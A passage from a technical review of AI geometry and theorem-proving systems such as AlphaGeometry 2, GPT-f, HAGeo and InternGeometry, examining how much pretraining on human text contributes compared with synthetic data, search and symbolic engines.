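When the fine-tuning dataset grows tenfold, the number of characters that pretraining is worth grows only about 1.5 times. That number is twelve times the size of the dataset for 200 million characters of Python, and about 4% of its size for 200 billion.

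The table illustrates only the shape of the effect, because geometry would have its own constants and its symbols are often whole words, not characters. The last row is also an extrapolation, because Hernandez and colleagues found a good fit only when data was scarce, and their whole Python collection had 22 billion characters.

Later work prefers a different formula. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models the loss as

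L = (G + A · p^−α) · f^−β + E

where p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants (α and β have new values here). Under this formula, a given amount of pretraining always multiplies the fine-tuning data by the same factor, however much of it there is. But the gap in loss still fades, because pretraining affects only a term that shrinks towards zero as f grows. Both formulas therefore fit what happened with AlphaGeometry 2.

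Pretraining can even do harm. When Hernandez and colleagues trained their smallest models, with about a million parameters, on more than 100 million characters of Python, the models that started from random weights did better than the pretrained ones. They call this "ossification" and suggest that pretrained weights can become hard to change. They also warned that large models might behave differently, and the 3.3-billion-parameter geometry models showed no sign of ossification.

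### How quickly a geometry model learns

AlphaGeometry 2's learning curve suggests that a head start from pretraining on human text would not have mattered for long. Chervonyi and colleagues found that after 250 training steps, or about 200 million tokens, the language model had already raised the number of problems solved to 27, from the 16 that the engine solves alone. The best total with a single search tree is 38, so half of the language model's gain came in those first 250 steps.

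The AlphaGeometry2 paper doesn't say which of its three training setups produced this curve. If it came from the fine-tuned Gemini model, pretraining on mathematical text may have contributed to the fast start.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining on text helps when geometry data is scarce. In *Euclid-Omni*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained on mathematical text, on only 100,000 synthetic problems. Paired with their symbolic engine, the model solved 22 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30. The original AlphaGeometry solved 21 after training on 20 million proofs, 200 times as many.

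The comparison exaggerates the benefit of text. All 100,000 problems required auxiliary constructions, while only about 1.8 million of AlphaGeometry's 20 million proofs contained one, so AlphaGeometry had only about 18 times as many relevant examples. The Euclid-Omni model is also more than 40 times larger, and its engine alone solves two more problems. Li and colleagues report no run in which the same network was trained on the same problems from random weights.

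Two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each solved just one more problem than the engine alone when given instructions but no geometry training. GPT-4 had done the same in the earlier test. Pretraining on mathematical text may still have helped the fine-tuned model learn more from each example.

### A prover with a small library

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) provides the clearest test outside geometry. It presents GPT-f, a prover for the formal language Metamath, where each proof step applies an earlier theorem by substituting expressions for its variables.

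For example, a proof that 3 + 2 = 5 can use the theorem that two things equal to a third are equal to each other. The prover must choose the third thing. A good choice is 4 + 1, because 5 is defined as 4 + 1, which leaves only 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 to prove. But 4 + 1 doesn't appear in the goal, and there are infinitely many other expressions to try. Choosing it is much like choosing an auxiliary point, and Polu and Sutskever hoped that language models would be good at such choices.

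The main Metamath library contained about 38,000 proofs, or roughly a billion tokens (the symbols a language model reads). The from-scratch models went through this data about 18 times. The other models had first trained on 260 billion tokens of web text, and some of them on another 16 billion tokens of either code or a mix of code, mathematics papers and answers from a mathematics forum.

| Training before Metamath | Theorems proved, 160M parameters | Theorems proved, 700M parameters |
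|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 31.6% |
| Web text | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Web text, then code | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| Web text, then the mathematical mixture | 34.8% | 42.6% |

The test had about 1,000 theorems, so the best pretraining helped the larger model prove about 110 more. That gain is far too large to be due to chance, although the one-point differences between code and the mathematical mixture could be.

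Ordinary web text accounted for 8 of the 11 percentage points that the larger model gained. This makes it less likely that training only on mathematics, and leaving out everything about people, would keep the benefits of text. However, the experiment didn't include a model trained only on mathematics, which might have gained most of the same benefit.

Pretraining also made model size more useful. Going from 160 million to 700 million parameters added 2.6 points when the models were trained from scratch, but 7.8 points when they were first pretrained on the mathematical mixture. Hernandez and colleagues later found the same pattern with Python. When data was scarce, increasing size stopped helping models trained from scratch but kept helping pretrained ones.

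Polu and Sutskever thought that pretraining taught the models features useful for formal reasoning, though they said many of these might be shallow and mostly about syntax.

They also tried synthetic proofs. Their programs could generate correct proofs about arithmetic and simple algebra, and a few hundred of these made up about 1% of the training data. With 100 examples of nine-digit addition, the smaller model's success rate on such problems rose from 13% to 78%. But when they increased the synthetic share to 5%, the models proved fewer theorems from the library. Synthetic proofs from a small part of mathematics can make a model much better at that part, but adding more of them doesn't replace proofs from other areas.

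### Later provers usually start from text

Research on general theorem proving has since moved largely to Lean, a formal language with a much bigger library. Researchers now usually start with a pretrained model and compare kinds of further training, so their experiments provide little evidence about what pretraining on human text contributes.

*daVinci-Prover* (2026) compared two sets of proving data for training Qwen3.5-9B. One set, with 8.4 billion tokens, taught the model to work with the proof checker step by step. The other, with 25.3 billion tokens, taught general skills such as breaking a problem into parts. The smaller set, whose examples were closer to the final task, helped more on two of the tests, and combining the sets worked best. However, every model in the comparison had already been pretrained on human text.

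In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) describe their prover as trained "from scratch", but its training also included text. They started with random weights and trained the network first on 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library. The prover then learned from its own successful proofs. They say that training on existing data has to come first because producing valid and varied proof steps is hard. They don't test a version trained without the text.

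NanoProof proves 50.8% of the problems in the test half of MiniF2F, a collection of olympiad and undergraduate problems. Kripner and Straka list stronger provers built on large pretrained models, including Goedel-Prover-V2 at 88.1% and Seed-Prover at 99.6%. The stronger systems also used vastly more computing power, so the gap doesn't measure how much pretraining on text helps. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with a good search could compete with the same computing power.

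Synthetic data has become common in Lean too. In *LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving Hinges on Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explored many intermediate proof states to collect varied next steps, and their prover reached 60.74% on MiniF2F. But they used this data to fine-tune an existing language model rather than to replace its pretraining.

Human text can also supply the problems. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) turned ordinary mathematical writing into 1.64 million formal statements, and its model then had to find the proofs. AlphaGeometry avoids this step because its generator produces a proof with each theorem.

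### Can abstract data replace some of the text?

Pretraining on human text may help a prover partly because it teaches general skills, such as finding a relevant item far back in a sequence. Data with no human content can also teach some of these skills.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, generated sequences of grids whose cells change over time. A small random neural network determines each cell's next state from its neighbours, and each sequence uses a different network. To predict what comes next, a language model has to work out the hidden rule from the earlier grids.

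Lee and colleagues trained models briefly on this data before ordinary training on text. A first stage of 164 million tokens of cellular automata gave the final model about 5% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. The benefit for reasoning was smaller. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% with no first stage to 37.9%.

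Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, found something similar with simple exercises such as sorting a list or removing repeated items. A small amount of this data let their models reach the usual loss with 55% of the natural-language data, 67% of the code or 86% of the informal mathematics. In tests on small models, shuffling the symbols within each exercise removed the benefit, so it came from the structure of the data and not from extra training alone.

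These results make it plausible that a prover could get part of its head start without pretraining on human text, but they don't show that it could get all of it. Both teams did most of their training on ordinary datasets, and neither tested formal theorem proving. A direct test would repeat the GPT-f experiment with three models of the same size, one with no pretraining, one pretrained on text and one pretrained on abstract data, and train all three on the same small library of proofs.

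### Why geometry can do without text

Three features of olympiad geometry probably explain why a model can learn it without human text.

AlphaGeometry's proof generator is complete only in the sense that its engine derives every fact its rules can reach from a random figure. Random figures may rarely contain the patterns found in olympiad problems, and theorems beyond the engine's rules never appear. But the same engine also has to finish the proofs when the system solves a problem, so a theorem its rules can't reach would be of little use as training data. The programs that produced GPT-f's synthetic proofs were not matched in this way to the library they were meant to help with.

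The supply of synthetic data is also practically unlimited. According to *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), the developers of another solver, TongGeometry, extracted 6 billion problems from just over 100 million figures. Unlike AlphaGeometry's developers, they used existing human problems as a guide.

A fast proof checker is not enough to make pretraining on text unnecessary, since Metamath has one and text still helped GPT-f considerably. AlphaGeometry's engine also finds the routine steps, so its language model can be useful after learning only to choose points. In Metamath, the model has to write every step, and the synthetic proofs for adding two nine-digit numbers took 48 steps on average. The engine's speed matters for the training data too, because the generator must run it repeatedly to remove unnecessary points.

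The original geometry language has only nine basic relations, so even a modest dataset can contain millions of examples of each. Mathlib has more than 124,000 definitions, many of which presumably appear in only a few proofs. A model pretrained on mathematical text can probably infer roughly what a theorem called `Nat.le_trans` is for, which is chaining inequalities between natural numbers, while a model trained from scratch has to learn this from a handful of examples.

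A small language also makes it easier to start without existing data, as an experiment in propositional logic shows. Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, built a prover that began with only three axioms and one rule of inference, which derives Y from X and "X implies Y". It had no text, no library of proofs and no training problems.

At each step, the prover either adds an axiom to a stack of formulas or applies the rule to the top two formulas. Whenever the stack holds a single formula, that formula is a theorem and the steps so far are its proof. Five steps are enough to prove "A implies A", for example. If the prover misses its target but proves another theorem, it learns from that proof as if that theorem had been the goal.

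After each round of training, Ota and colleagues select general theorems that are hard for the prover to prove again, and make each one available as a single step. The prover discovered tens of thousands of theorems this way and found proofs for problems written by people.

The method works from the start because there are only four possible moves, so even random choices produce some theorems. In Lean, a proof step is text that may have to name one of many thousands of theorems, and a network with random weights would almost never write a valid one. A prover that learns from its own successes needs some to begin with, and in a language as large as Lean, training on human proofs and text is the easiest way to get them.

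It's unclear how much each feature matters, because geometry has all three and no experiment has removed them one at a time. The generator is probably the most important, since a model with enough proofs on every topic could learn a large language too. But nobody has built a generator that covers most of mathematics as thoroughly as AlphaGeometry's covers its small part.

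## How do solvers with no neural network, and solvers built on general models, compare?

Solving olympiad geometry problems may not require much from a language model, just as it seems to require little human text. In December 2025, a team from ETH Zurich, Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles presented HAGeo, a geometry solver with no neural network. It solves 28 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, three more than the original AlphaGeometry. In the same month, researchers in Shanghai presented InternGeometry, which uses a general-purpose language model that reasons in ordinary language. It solves 44 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50, two more than AlphaGeometry 2.

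Both systems help show which parts of the job a model has to learn and which parts a good engine and many attempts can handle. But neither team set out to measure what a solver loses by not being trained on human text, and both systems differ from AlphaGeometry in several ways at once.

### Choosing points by measuring the figure

Duan, Liang and colleagues describe HAGeo in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. The program first runs a symbolic engine on the problem as given. If that fails, it adds up to six points, one after another, and runs the engine again. If that fails too, it discards the new points and starts over, up to 4,096 times for a problem in IMO-AG-30.

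HAGeo chooses its points by looking for coincidences. The engine already keeps coordinates for an example figure, because it has to check, for instance, that the three corners of a triangle don't lie on one line. Two lines nearly always cross somewhere, so their crossing point is nothing special. If a third line passes through the same point, there is probably a reason. The program lists candidates of these kinds and picks from them at random:

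- a point where at least three lines or circles meet
- the midpoint of two points, if it happens to lie on some other line or circle
- the reflection of one point through another, if it lies on some other line or circle
- the foot of a perpendicular, if it lies on another line as well
- a second copy of an existing point, defined by different lines or circles through it
- a completely random construction

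For example, D in the altitude figure is the point where the altitudes of triangle ABC meet. Suppose a problem also includes the circle through the midpoints of the three sides. The midpoint of AD lies on that circle by a well-known theorem, but HAGeo can find this without the theorem by measuring the figure.

A coincidence in one figure is not a proof, so the engine still has to derive every step. AlphaGeometry 2's models get similar hints from the analysis string, which lists facts that hold numerically in the diagram. Unlike those models, HAGeo's rules choose points based only on the figure, not the theorem to be proved, so the program relies on repeated attempts to find a point that helps with the proof.

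The handwritten heuristics in the original AlphaGeometry paper, which solved 18 problems, were cruder. Duan and colleagues point out that these heuristics only matched fixed patterns, such as adding the midpoint of AD whenever the problem mentions the midpoints of AB and CD. They were a weak baseline for the language model, even though they looked like the fairest one.

### Random points solve 25 problems

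Duan and colleagues also tried adding points entirely at random. Their engine then solved 25 of the 30 problems, the same total that Google DeepMind reported for AlphaGeometry.

They then built a larger test, HAGeo-409, from olympiad-level problems that users of a Chinese mathematics app had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. Its problems have an average rating of 3.47, compared with 2.85 for IMO-AG-30. In the comparison below, HAGeo and the random method each had 2,048 attempts per problem, and AlphaGeometry ran with a reduced search.

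| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 7 | 65 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

With 8,192 attempts, random points solve 218 problems and HAGeo solves 287.

The methods used different engines, which may explain most of the gap between them. The results therefore don't show that AlphaGeometry's language model is worse than chance. HAGeo's engine takes 1.75 seconds on average for a problem in IMO-AG-30, while AlphaGeometry's takes 42.77 seconds on the same machine. At those speeds, a computer with 64 processors can run AlphaGeometry's engine about 8,000 times in the 90 minutes allowed, and HAGeo's nearly 200,000 times.

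To fit the time limit, Duan and colleagues cut AlphaGeometry's search to a beam of 16, with 64 suggestions per figure and eight rounds. That allows about 7,200 suggestions, 3% of the original maximum. They also stopped each engine run after 60 seconds. AlphaGeometry's engine already averaged 43 seconds before any points were added, so it probably hit this limit often on larger figures.

HAGeo's engine also accepts coinciding points, as AlphaGeometry 2's does, so it can finish some proofs that the older engine cannot, regardless of how the auxiliary points are chosen.

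The breakdown by difficulty fits this explanation, since a stronger engine would help most with problems that need only one or two fairly obvious points. Adding random points solves 27 more problems than AlphaGeometry does, and the whole difference comes from problems rated below 4. Each method solves 15 of the harder ones.

AlphaGeometry's score on this collection is also uncertain. The later GenesisGeo paper lists its score as 112 problems instead of 177, so the result seems to depend a lot on how people run the system.

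A better experiment would connect AlphaGeometry's language model, which is publicly available, to HAGeo's engine. If the model then solved many more problems than random points did with the same number of engine runs, that would show its training had taught it to choose points better than chance. Duan and colleagues don't report this combination. Their cleanest comparison is between HAGeo and random points, which use the same engine. HAGeo's heuristics solve 59 more problems, so the choice of points clearly matters.

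### An error in one of AlphaGeometry's proofs

Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with 24 problems in IMO-AG-30 instead of 25, because they found a mistake in its published proof of Problem 1 from 2020. The faulty step uses two facts about angles:

∠OPM = ∠ONM and ∠ODE = ∠ONE

From these, the engine derives that the angle between PO and AM equals the angle between DO and AZ. By other facts, PM and AM are the same line, and so are DE and AZ, so the conclusion amounts to ∠OPM = ∠ODE. That would follow if ∠ONM = ∠ONE, which is true if M, N and E lie on one line. But the proof never establishes that they do.

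The theorem is true, and later systems have also solved the problem. Duan and colleagues think an error in the engine's code may have caused the mistake. The language model didn't cause it, since it only suggests points. A symbolic engine guarantees correct proofs only if its programmers have implemented the rules correctly. Duan and colleagues had an olympiad gold medallist check HAGeo's proofs by hand.

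### Algebra that needs no extra points

Wu's method, which works with polynomial equations, uses neither a language model nor auxiliary points. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 problems with it, including two of the five that AlphaGeometry missed. Together, the two systems therefore solve 27 problems, which was a record in April 2024.

Wu's method combined with deductive rules like those in AlphaGeometry's engine, without a language model, solved 21 problems. The engine alone solves 14, so Wu's method adds seven and AlphaGeometry's language model adds 11. Five problems are in both groups, so algebra alone can solve almost half of the problems that AlphaGeometry solved only by adding points.

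Wu's method can fail when the polynomials get too large, and AlphaGeometry can fail when it doesn't find the right point to add. This difference is probably why combining them works so well. The number of solved problems is also a poor measure of how much a model has learned about choosing points, because another kind of engine can make that choice unnecessary.

### Can such a test reveal a cost of ignorance?

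AlphaGeometry 2's developers found that a model pretrained on mathematical text did about as well as one trained from scratch. If adding random points is enough to solve most olympiad problems, the two models may have performed similarly only because both were good enough for the test.

A simple calculation shows how a long search can hide a difference between models. If each attempt has an independent chance p of leading to a proof, the chance of finding one within K attempts is

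1 − (1 − p)^K

In this hypothetical example, model B is always five times as likely as model A to suggest the right points.

| Problem | Model | Chance per attempt | Chance within 32 attempts | Chance within 4,096 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | A | 0.1% | 3% | 98% |
| Moderate | B | 0.5% | 15% | Almost 100% |
| Very hard | A | 0.001% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Very hard | B | 0.005% | 0.2% | 19% |

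The models look equally good on the moderate problem when each gets 4,096 attempts. A difference appears when the search is much shorter or the problem is much harder.

AlphaGeometry 2's own results show that search greatly increases the number of problems it solves. Without search, the models solve only 9 of the 26 problems that need an extra point, even with 32 varied samples. A full search tree solves 22 problems that the engine can't solve alone. So for most of these problems, the useful points were not among the first few the models suggested.

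Tests with few attempts would therefore be a good place to look for a benefit from human text. The developers could give the fine-tuned Gemini model and its from-scratch counterpart one attempt each, then 32, and compare the results. The published scores for one and 32 samples aren't reported separately for each training setup. Random points would be a useful third comparison, since nobody knows how many of the 26 problems a solver using them would solve in 32 attempts.

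The 30-problem test is also too small. On it, HAGeo's carefully designed heuristics solve three more problems than random points do. Even if HAGeo solved every problem that random points did, the two-sided sign test would give p = 0.25. The test therefore has little chance of detecting a subtler benefit, such as one from training on mathematical text. On HAGeo-409, where the difference is 59 problems, p is below 0.01 however the two sets of solved problems overlap.

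The direct comparison used the 50-problem set. No published result shows how well adding random points would work on that set with AlphaGeometry 2's engine, but it might work well because that engine is also very fast and accepts coinciding points.

The tie is still a valid result. If random attempts and a fast engine can solve most olympiad geometry problems, a solver loses little by having nothing else. But the tie can't be expected to carry over to tasks where random attempts make no progress.

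### A general model that can ask the engine questions

*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a much larger role than AlphaGeometry's had. Its system, InternGeometry, is built on InternThinker-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. At each step, the model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, then either adds a point or proposes an intermediate claim for the engine to check.

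On the altitude problem, for example, such a model could add E and then have the engine try to prove that triangles ABE and DCE have the same shape. If the engine succeeds, the model can look for a way to use that fact. If not, it can try another claim or another point.

InternGeometry gets 256 attempts at each problem. A single attempt can take 200 steps, which produce more text than the model can use well, so a separate part of the program shortens the history to a list of what the model tried and what happened. It also rejects repeated actions, because the model tends to get stuck in a loop.

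Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what they contributed:

| Version | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 44 |
| Without the filter for repeated and malformed actions | 38 |
| Can add points but not propose claims | 35 |
| Can only add points, with no written reasoning | 23 |
| Without the shortened history | 20 |

The version that solves 23 problems works much like AlphaGeometry's language model, suggesting points without explaining them. AlphaGeometry 2 solves 38 with a single search tree, even though its largest model is about a tenth the size. The search methods and engines differ, and a model trained to reason before acting may do badly when it can't. Still, these results don't suggest that a large general model is better than a small specialised one at choosing auxiliary points without reasoning first.

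The general model solves 12 more problems when it can reason in writing, and another nine when it can also test intermediate claims. This suggests a limit to AlphaGeometry 2's comparison between pretraining and training from scratch. Both models in that comparison only had to continue a string with a useful point. Neither had an opportunity to plan, explain or revise its ideas, which a model could learn to do from human text. The comparison found that pretraining on text didn't make a model better at this narrow task, but it couldn't show whether pretraining would let a model do a different and more useful one.

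InternGeometry also has more information about itself than AlphaGeometry's model had. Its input includes a record of its own attempts and whether they worked.

### What the 13,000 examples leave out

Zhao and colleagues emphasise how little geometry data InternGeometry needed. It trained on 13,000 examples, or 0.004% of the number that AlphaGeometry 2 used. That count leaves out a lot, so it doesn't show that training on human text can replace 300 million synthetic theorems.

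It leaves out everything InternThinker had already learned. Models of this size typically train on trillions of symbols of text, and this one had also been trained in mathematical reasoning. The experiment would fail with random starting weights, because 13,000 geometry problems would not teach a network to reason in ordinary language.

InternGeometry's examples are also much longer than AlphaGeometry's, since they contain whole sequences of thoughts and actions. InternGeometry trained on 1.9 billion symbols, while Zhao and colleagues put AlphaGeometry 2's total at up to a trillion. By that measure, InternGeometry used about 0.2% as much data, which is still small but 50 times the headline figure.

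About 7,000 of the examples came from existing problems. Zhao and colleagues trained a second copy of InternThinker to translate them into the engine's language. After learning from these examples, the model solved 22 of the 50 olympiad problems. Reinforcement learning on 6,000 synthetic problems then raised the total to 44.

In this second stage, a step earned a reward only if the whole proof succeeded and the step itself was useful. A claim counted as useful if the engine could prove it, and a new point if the final proof used it. The program adjusted the difficulty of the problems so that the model would succeed about half the time. With a success rate of p, the average strength of the learning signal is

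2√(p(1 − p))

This is 1 when p is 50%, but only 0.28 when p is 2%, because a model that almost always fails learns little from most attempts. The model solved a total of 24 problems after training only on hard problems, 29 after training only on easy ones, and 38 after training on the same mixture in no particular order.

InternGeometry was trained on rewards from its engine, so a programming error in that engine, like the one behind the 2020 proof, could have trained it to repeat a false step. There is no evidence that this happened.

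InternGeometry's engine is also richer than the original AlphaGeometry's. Zhao and colleagues started with Newclid and added theorems, support for coinciding points, and a way to move several points at once until they satisfy all of a problem's conditions. These additions may partly explain why InternGeometry solves two problems that AlphaGeometry 2 doesn't, Problem 6 from 2018 and Problem 6 from 2023. AlphaGeometry 2's engine lacked suitable techniques for both, and one of InternGeometry's added theorems concerns the power of a point, a quantity closely related to one of the missing techniques.

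InternGeometry solved every problem in the set except the six that AlphaGeometry 2's language can't express. A better model could not improve the score much without a different kind of engine.

Another worry is that InternThinker may have been trained on solutions to some of the test problems, all of which are from 2024 or earlier. This is less of a concern because InternGeometry also solved the geometry problem from the 2025 olympiad, and its proof for the 2018 problem was unlike the usual human ones. Most human solvers use inversion, trigonometry or complex numbers, while InternGeometry added a few well-chosen points and compared angles.

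The system needs less geometry data but uses a lot of computation on each problem. An average attempt produces about 90,000 symbols, so 256 attempts produce about 23 million. Zhao and colleagues accept that longer reasoning and a larger model require more computation, but argue that this is just another way to improve a solver.

### Which solvers started from text?

Several other teams have built solvers that divide the work as AlphaGeometry does but start from a pretrained model. The table compares them with the systems already described.

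| Solver | Starting weights | Geometry training data | Engine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Random | 100 million proofs | Solves 14 of 30 alone | 25 of 30 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Random for some models, Gemini for others | 300 million theorems | Solves 16 of 50 alone | 42 of 50 |
| TongGeometry | Pretrained, probably DeepSeek-Coder | Taken from 6.7 billion problems | Solves 18 of 30 alone | 30 of 30 |
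| Seed-Geometry | A Seed model pretrained on code and mathematics | 230 million problems | About 100 times faster than TongGeometry's | 43 of 50 |
| Euclid-Omni | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100,000 problems | Solves 16 of 30 alone | 22 of 30 |
| InternGeometry | InternThinker-32B | 13,000 examples | Newclid with additions | 44 of 50 |
| HAGeo | No network | None | Solves 15 of 30 alone | 28 of 30 |

Every newer solver in the table that has a neural network started from one already trained on human text, with TongGeometry the only doubtful case. In *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) write that they "fine-tuned two LLMs" and cite the paper on DeepSeek-Coder, a family of code-writing models. They don't name the starting model, but the citation strongly suggests that they used DeepSeek-Coder's weights.

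None of these teams reports training the same network from scratch for comparison. Starting from a pretrained model is easy and usually does no harm, so the teams' choice to do so is weak evidence that pretraining helps.

TongGeometry's engine also contributes a lot to its record. Alone, the engine solves four more problems than AlphaGeometry's, although it uses only geometric rules and no separate algebra. One of TongGeometry's two language models suggests points, and the other estimates how many steps remain. With only the first model, the system solves 28 problems, as many as HAGeo solves with no neural network. Adding the second brings the total to 30. The system runs on one desktop computer and takes at most 38 minutes per problem.

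On a larger test of 225 olympiad problems, the language models seem to contribute much more. TongGeometry's engine solves 101 alone, and the full system solves 183. AlphaGeometry's language model raises its engine's total only from 74 to 102. But Zhang and colleagues used statistics from a pool of human olympiad problems to guide TongGeometry's data generator, and drew the test from the same pool. The training data contains no test problems, but it probably resembles the test more closely than AlphaGeometry's random figures do.

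TongGeometry was also designed to invent problems. Its developers submitted ten of its problems to two competitions. One appeared in a competition's final paper, and two were shortlisted. China Daily (2026) emphasized this ability when *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work that January, and called AlphaGeometry a "passive solver" by comparison.

Seed-Geometry is a redesign of TongGeometry. *Seed-Prover* reports that a model was also trained to estimate the number of steps remaining, but its estimates were so inaccurate that it could make the search worse. Seed-Geometry therefore uses only the model that suggests points. That model receives the figure but not the statement to be proved, and HAGeo's heuristics also consider only the figure. If two of the strongest solvers can choose points without using the goal, much of the skill must lie in recognising which points belong in a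 figure. A model can learn this from synthetic figures, without any human text.

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with AlphaGeometry's engine, without any geometry training. Each model solved 17 of the 30 problems, the same number as with Euclid-Omni's own engine. They mostly solved easier problems that needed at most one extra point.

Adding random points solved 25 problems with HAGeo's engine, but this doesn't show that general models choose points worse than chance, because HAGeo's engine is faster and accepts coinciding points, and the random method could add up to six points at a time. General models have also improved a lot since those two came out. *MechGeo* (August 2026) reports that one of the newer models, GPT-5.6-Sol, produced a complete 569-line Lean proof for the geometry problem from the 2026 olympiad in about 82 minutes.

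## Why did developers turn to general models?

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof on that year's olympiad problems. In July 2025, it entered a version of Gemini that reads problems and writes proofs in ordinary language. In between, the AlphaGeometry 2 team reported that pretraining on mathematical text had not made a language model better at geometry on its own. Google DeepMind probably changed approach for other reasons, and convenience is the obvious candidate.

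Convenience could mean several things here:

- reusing a training pipeline that Google already had
- accepting problems in ordinary language, so that nobody has to translate them
- covering every olympiad subject with one system

In their own statements, the developers emphasize ordinary language most. Reuse of the pipeline is mostly an inferred reason, and it can't explain why they gave up training without text, because a pipeline contains no text.

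### A pipeline that already existed

Chervonyi and colleagues say that a narrow geometry language, a slow engine and the "capacity" of the language model held the first AlphaGeometry back. Capacity usually means how much a network can learn, which depends on its size and design. They don't list the lack of human text in the model's training data as a limitation.

The developers come closest to citing convenience when they say that Gemini's pipeline let them simplify training to a single phase. In its July 2024 announcement, Google DeepMind instead cites performance, saying that basing the model on Gemini and training it on much more synthetic data helped it with harder problems. The developers don't mention other possible advantages, such as tested code and engineers who already maintain it.

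Chervonyi and colleagues had a different motive for trying a model that had learned from human mathematics. They wanted to know whether a model that could already solve problems would do better after fine-tuning on geometry, so they hoped that human text would improve performance. The pretrained model only tied with the one trained from scratch, which gave that hope little support.

### Who reads the problem?

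Hand translation is a weakness that the developers state plainly. Chervonyi and colleagues call it "a major weakness" of AlphaGeometry and similar systems.

Even a very short translation leaves room for error. In the isosceles triangle theorem, the claim that the angles at B and C are equal becomes:

`eqangle b a b c c b c a`

This means the turn from line BA to line BC equals the turn from line CB to line CA. The order of the lines matters because the language distinguishes clockwise turns from anticlockwise ones. If a translator swaps the last two lines and writes `c a c b`, the statement is false for every isosceles triangle.

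The program that draws AlphaGeometry 2's figures should catch this mistake, because it looks for coordinates that satisfy both the premises and the goal, and none exist. It couldn't catch a mistranslation that states a different true theorem, and the engine would then produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Formalization is also harder than translation between human languages, because it often means restating the problem in another form. The geometry problem from the 2026 olympiad is a good example. Evan Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, gives its text and a solution. M and N are the midpoints of sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC, and K and L are points inside the triangle such that

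∠KBA = ∠ACL, ∠LBK = ∠LNC and ∠LCK = ∠BMK

O is the centre of the circle through A, K and L. The task is to prove that OM = ON.

All three conditions involve both K and L. The first AlphaGeometry's language places points one at a time, so whichever of the two came later would have to satisfy all three conditions. The language allows at most two conditions on each point, so it can't express this statement as it stands.

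Chen's solution starts by adding X, where line BK meets AC, and Y, where line CL meets AB. With these points, each angle condition says that four points lie on a circle, and the figure can grow in order:

1. Choose X on AC.
2. Put Y where AB meets the circle through B, C and X.
3. Put L where CY meets the circle through X, N and B.
4. Put K where BX meets the circle through Y, M and C.

Anyone who translates the problem this way has already found the first step of the solution. AlphaGeometry 2's language allows more conditions per point, so a direct translation should be possible.

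### How many problems the translation loses

The AlphaGeometry 2 team prompted Gemini with hand-translated examples, and it correctly formalized 33 of the 44 olympiad problems that the formal language can express. It made almost no mistakes on the easier ones.

The other six problems in IMO-AG-50, or 12%, stay outside the language however good the translator is. Chervonyi and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 the fully automated system would solve, but their figures set limits on the answer:

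| Stage | Problems left, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The language can express the problem | 44 |
| Gemini also translates it correctly | 33 |
| The solver also proves it | 31 to 33 |

The last row gives a range because the two expressible problems that the solver can't prove may or may not be among the 33. Seventeen problems drop out before the language model suggests any points, and at most two drop out afterwards. With hand translation, the system solves 42 problems, so Gemini's translation errors reduce the total by nine to 11. Improving the language model could have added at most two problems to the 42.

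These numbers come from one prompt and one generation of Gemini. In their preprint, Chervonyi and colleagues expected better results from more examples and from fine-tuning the translator. Later models would presumably make fewer errors with the same prompt. Chervonyi and colleagues don't say whether the hand-translated examples overlapped with the 44 test problems. If they did, the success rate on unfamiliar problems was lower than reported.

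Other developers were also wary of automatic translation. Google DeepMind used a fine-tuned Gemini model to translate about a million problems into Lean for AlphaProof's training, but had people translate the 2024 contest problems. A mistranslated training problem does little harm, because AlphaProof can still practise by proving or disproving the resulting statement, but solving a mistranslated contest problem earns no points.

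### Is that a matter of convenience or a real cost?

Translating an olympiad's one or two geometry problems by hand is only a nuisance, since an expert can do it once before the solver starts. But the need for hand translation seriously limits a tool that thousands of people might use, because few of them could write the geometry language. Kumar and Garrabrant warned of this problem in 2019.

A model trained only on synthetic geometry never learns a human language, no matter how much data it gets. It can't read a problem written in one, so it always depends on a person or another model to translate the problem.

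However, the translation bottleneck comes from the lack of human text in training, not from the model's lack of knowledge about itself. Reading a problem about triangles takes some English and some mathematics, but no knowledge of language models or of who is setting the problem and why. A translator trained on text that never mentions AI could in principle do the job. The bottleneck is therefore a good argument for training solvers on human text, but a much weaker one for including text about AI.

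AlphaGeometry 2 separates translating a problem from solving it, and the solver receives only Gemini's one-line translation. Gemini may well be able to identify an olympiad problem and state that people use olympiads to test AI systems, but the translation can't include that information, so a solver trained from scratch on synthetic proofs still has no access to it.

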